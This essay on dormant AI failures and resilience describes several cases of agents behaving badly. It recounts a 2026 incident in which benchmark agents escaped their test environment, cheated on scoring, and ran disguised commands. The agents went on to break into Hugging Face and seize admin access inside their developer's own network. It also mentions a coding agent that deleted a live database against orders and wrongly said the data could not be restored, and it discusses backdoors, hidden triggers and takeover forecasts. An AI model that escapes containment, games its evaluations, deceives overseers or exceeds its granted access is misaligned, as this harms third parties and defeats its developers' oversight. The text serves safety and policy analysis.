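Something close to this happened in Ukraine in 2017. Hackers, whom the American and British governments later identified as Russian military, put a backdoor into updates of M.E.Doc, tax accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. On 27 June, the day before a national holiday, they used it to send out NotPetya, which destroyed the data on each computer it reached. It spread through company networks to firms around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. According to the security company ESET, a smaller outbreak in May had probably come through the same updates, but people did not trace it to the accounting software in time to prevent the June attack.

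Waiting is also risky for the attacker. If routine updates have a 5% chance each month of removing a planted failure, it has only about a 54% chance of surviving a year. Someone may also find it. An attacker with an unreliable backdoor might therefore use it early for a smaller gain, which would warn everyone else while doing less harm. A system that chose when to act would face the same trade-off if it expected its developer to replace it soon. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if developers inspect and update their models often enough to make waiting risky.

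### The attack on Hugging Face

No dormant failure in a powerful AI system is publicly known to have done catastrophic damage, so the reply about first harms has had few real tests. The closest case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, in an environment it meant to keep off the internet. The agents that got out were mostly running a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

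| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents, the first on an improvised message board |
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team sees an agent using the board, and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the benchmark and advise that the tests can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have tampered with an internal service and takes it offline. Tests resume on 7 July |
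| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
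| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI reading records of the agents' work. Two came from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate all of these agents from one another. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that roughly 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

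The agents had found a way to work out the benchmark's answers before the attack began. Their written reasoning showed that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got each answer, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. Most of the agents that joined the attack were looking for information about the scorer so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, collected passwords and keys for several of its internal services, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew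 Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). On 19 July, agents from a different internal model gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI linked the agents to the attack nine days after they ran their first command on Hugging Face's machines. On 17 July, before it made that link, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. The delay was 55 days if counted from 26 May, when OpenAI's staff first saw an agent doing something similar.

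The incident is a poor test of dormancy. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, and it ran the agents without its usual instructions and automatic reviews. It later found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with those instructions in place. The failure also may not have been dormant. The improvised messaging had started in training, and OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that the model probed its surroundings more and more as the run went on. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but the impossible tasks were not rare. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

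Staged trust assumes that the organisation decides how much authority a system has at each stage. The research model was still in internal testing, with no record of public use, and a sealed test is about the least consequential work that anyone can give a system. But these agents ended up with much more authority than OpenAI had granted them.

### Two readings of the incident

A defender of resilience can point out that the harm stayed limited and people learned from it. Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI-based defences to detect the attack, and it shut the agents out within three days. OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. It has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The newsletter Hyperdimensional notes that the agents never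 copied their own weights or looked for other computers to run on. OpenAI could have switched off the machines they ran on at any time.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, found the incident much more alarming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post giving her personal views, she calls it a major warning shot that may be the last one people get. To her, it feels more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to an AI takeover. The takeover she has in mind involves agents that keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, draw newer models into it and weaken the systems that would detect them. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up such a foothold within six months.

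Cotra's main evidence is that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. The investigators saw only small and fairly obvious tests of this technique, but could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and showed little interest in fooling people. She thinks they could easily have covered their tracks better if they had been trying to deceive the investigators. The investigation also covered events only up to 13 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* complains that OpenAI has explained very little about what happened after agents gained control of part of its own network.

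Several things limited the damage. The agents were trying to score well on a test and did not seek out things to destroy. Their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines. Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that an organisation with weaker defences could have suffered much more. Some luck was also involved, as many of the agents' runs, including those of every main coordinator that the investigators identified, ended together around the start of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

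OpenAI's controls did little to limit the harm to Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not recognise the attack until a week after the agents had lost access. This is good evidence for downstream defence and against relying on the developer to notice an attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

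Cotra's larger forecast is harder to assess. Her "more than 50%" is an impression, and several readers of her post asked how an attack on a data company would lead to a takeover. The explanation she added requires agents to pursue a foothold for months, while these agents pursued test scores for days. Her claim about what agents will be able to do by early 2027 is easier to check, if companies look for hidden footholds and publish what they find.

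### Why small failures say little about large ones

More cases came to light that summer. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the systems of real organisations. UK AISI recorded 17 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests and found no evidence that the actions caused harm. Someone could reasonably conclude from incidents like these that first failures tend to be survivable.

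The count is weak evidence, partly because the systems keep changing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had run into the same obstacle in its test environment and given up. Even a long record of models giving up would not have predicted the one that persisted. The authority that systems have at the time also limits the harm they can do, and companies plan to give their agents more authority.

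Accidents in some industries are also very unequal in size. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied 175 accidents and incidents in nuclear power. The two most expensive, Chernobyl and Fukushima, cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 combined. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the typical accident became cheaper, but the largest became far larger. They found that costs followed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than *x* times the minimum is:

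*x*^(−α)

They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.6, about one accident in 63 would cost more than 1,000 times the minimum. Even so, there would be a 73% chance that 20 accidents in a row included none that large. There would be about a 22% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 accidents cost more than a million times the minimum. An industry with this distribution would look safe for long periods and then have a disaster worse than everything before it.

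Nobody has enough data to draw such a curve for AI, and it may look quite different. But 20 small failures would be compatible with either a gentle curve or a dangerous one. The record is even less informative when attackers choose the triggers, because an attacker with a valuable backdoor has good reason to keep it from appearing there.

It is safer to estimate the worst case by assuming a system will do the most harmful thing its current access allows. The payments assistant could lose $20,000, whatever its record.

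### Limits that work without knowing the failure

Least privilege works against any kind of failure, as the limit on the payments account shows, but people can underestimate a system's access if they add up its permissions one at a time. An agent that can reset passwords has, in effect, the access of everyone whose password it can reset. The agents in the OpenAI tests shared the credentials they found, so together they could reach far more than any one could alone. OpenAI concluded that no single control should count as fully reliable, and that companies should continually use AI agents to attack their own defences. Such tests could show a company how much authority its systems really have.

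Human approval can stop a harmful action before it happens, if the approver has a realistic chance of noticing it. In one of the UK AISI tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. A clerk who approves 200 payments a day has less chance of noticing a harmful one. If one payment in 50,000 is harmful, the clerk will see about one a year, and approving all the others will be correct. Approval works better when a firm requires it only for the few actions that nobody can undo. Reviewers can also misjudge what they see. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff reviewed what the agents were doing but judged that there was no need to stop.

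Backups help only if the failing system can't reach them. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, kept about 150 copies of the servers that controlled access to its network, and NotPetya wiped nearly all of them because they were connected to each other. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired, one copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had knocked it offline. Maersk used that copy to rebuild its network in about ten days, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. An AI agent with an administrator's permissions can often delete the backups along with the originals, so a firm needs at least one copy under an account that the agent cannot use.

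Rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier state, can undo some damage. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Rollback does little once private information has been disclosed. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, but it could not erase the agents' copies of its private code. Rolling back the model works if the latest update introduced the fault, as with GPT-4o's flattery, but an older version may have the same dormant failure.

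Buying from several suppliers limits how many systems fail together. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of failing badly on a given day. If all the hospitals in a region use the same model, there is a 1% chance that all of them are affected. If half use each model and the failures are independent, there is about a 2% chance that half the hospitals are affected and a one in 10,000 chance that they all are. A failure somewhere in the region is about twice as likely, but patients can almost always go to an unaffected hospital when one happens.

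Failures are rarely independent, however. In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people separately wrote a program to the same specification. Each program was very reliable, but in a million tests they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models learn from overlapping data, so they probably share faults too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI also had common causes. In all of them, testers had disabled some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some path to the internet. A customer who had switched from one company to another would not have avoided those conditions.

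### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer repair every copy. The failure that activates ten times a day is expected to activate 1,030 times before repair. If the company had published the weights, and a tenth of use stayed on old copies after the correction, the failure would continue about once a day, adding another 1,030 activations in less than three years. A planted failure is worse, because its trigger stays useful to the attacker for as long as anyone worth attacking uses an old copy.

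Open release also helps defend against dormant failures, because outsiders can scan the weights for backdoors and any laboratory can check a finding like CrowdStrike's about DeepSeek-R1. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their researchers will have the access that safety research needs.

When everybody relies on the same software, one hidden failure can reach them all. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the 2000s, when worms spread easily because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A single dominant AI model could create the same risk. Even if its developer could repair it within hours, a trigger tied to a future condition could set off every copy in the first minute. Open release reduces this risk only if people use different models. Thousands of products adapted from one popular open model may look varied but share the same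 backdoor, and nobody can update them centrally.

A developer could get some of the benefits of both hosted and open models by running a new model on its own servers for a year and then publishing the weights. Wide use during that year would reveal many failures with chance triggers while the developer could still repair them for everyone, and outsiders could inspect the model after its release. This would not help with chosen triggers or triggers that depend on future conditions, and it would delay people who want open models for research and defence.

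### Whether dormant failures favour nonproliferation

Critics of resilience often argue that because AI can have hidden failures, only a few organisations should have powerful AI. That conclusion needs more argument than it usually gets. Limiting the number of developers does not make any one model less likely to have a dormant failure, and making a licence depend on passing tests would not catch the failures that tests miss. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff had access to the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and it would be hard to restrict a model much further and still use it.

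Restriction helps more if one failure can harm people who do not use the system. Suppose that each advanced model has an independent 1% chance of carrying a failure that could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe. The chance that at least one model has such a failure is about 2% with two models and about 9.6% with ten. Ten models would still be better if a failure harmed only a model's own users, because each failure would reach fewer people. But if any one model could harm everyone, it would be better to have two, or none. The latter case resembles the one in which Wildavsky wanted anticipation, where a single error could spread through the whole system and leave no way back.

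The main disagreement is whether the most capable models have reached that point. The answer depends partly on whether agents could keep running on computers their developer does not control. Hyperdimensional predicts that this will happen eventually and argues that banning open models would not prevent it, because no regulation could reach every developer on Earth. Runaway agents could not multiply without limit, though, because running a large model takes a lot of computing power that someone has to pay for. The newsletter proposes a system, not yet built, that would give agents permanent identifiers, linked to a responsible person where there is one, so that banks and cloud companies could refuse service to agents with a criminal record.

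A government worried about dormant failures could therefore treat models differently according to how much harm they could do to people other than their users. For a model that drafts letters or answers customers, it has little reason to limit who can have the weights. For a model that can break into well-defended companies without help, it has much more reason to require secure storage of the weights, and to delay any open release until defenders have had time to use the model on their own systems. It could also require developers of such models to report testing incidents to an outside party, since OpenAI's agents first caused trouble in testing, where customers had no chance to notice.
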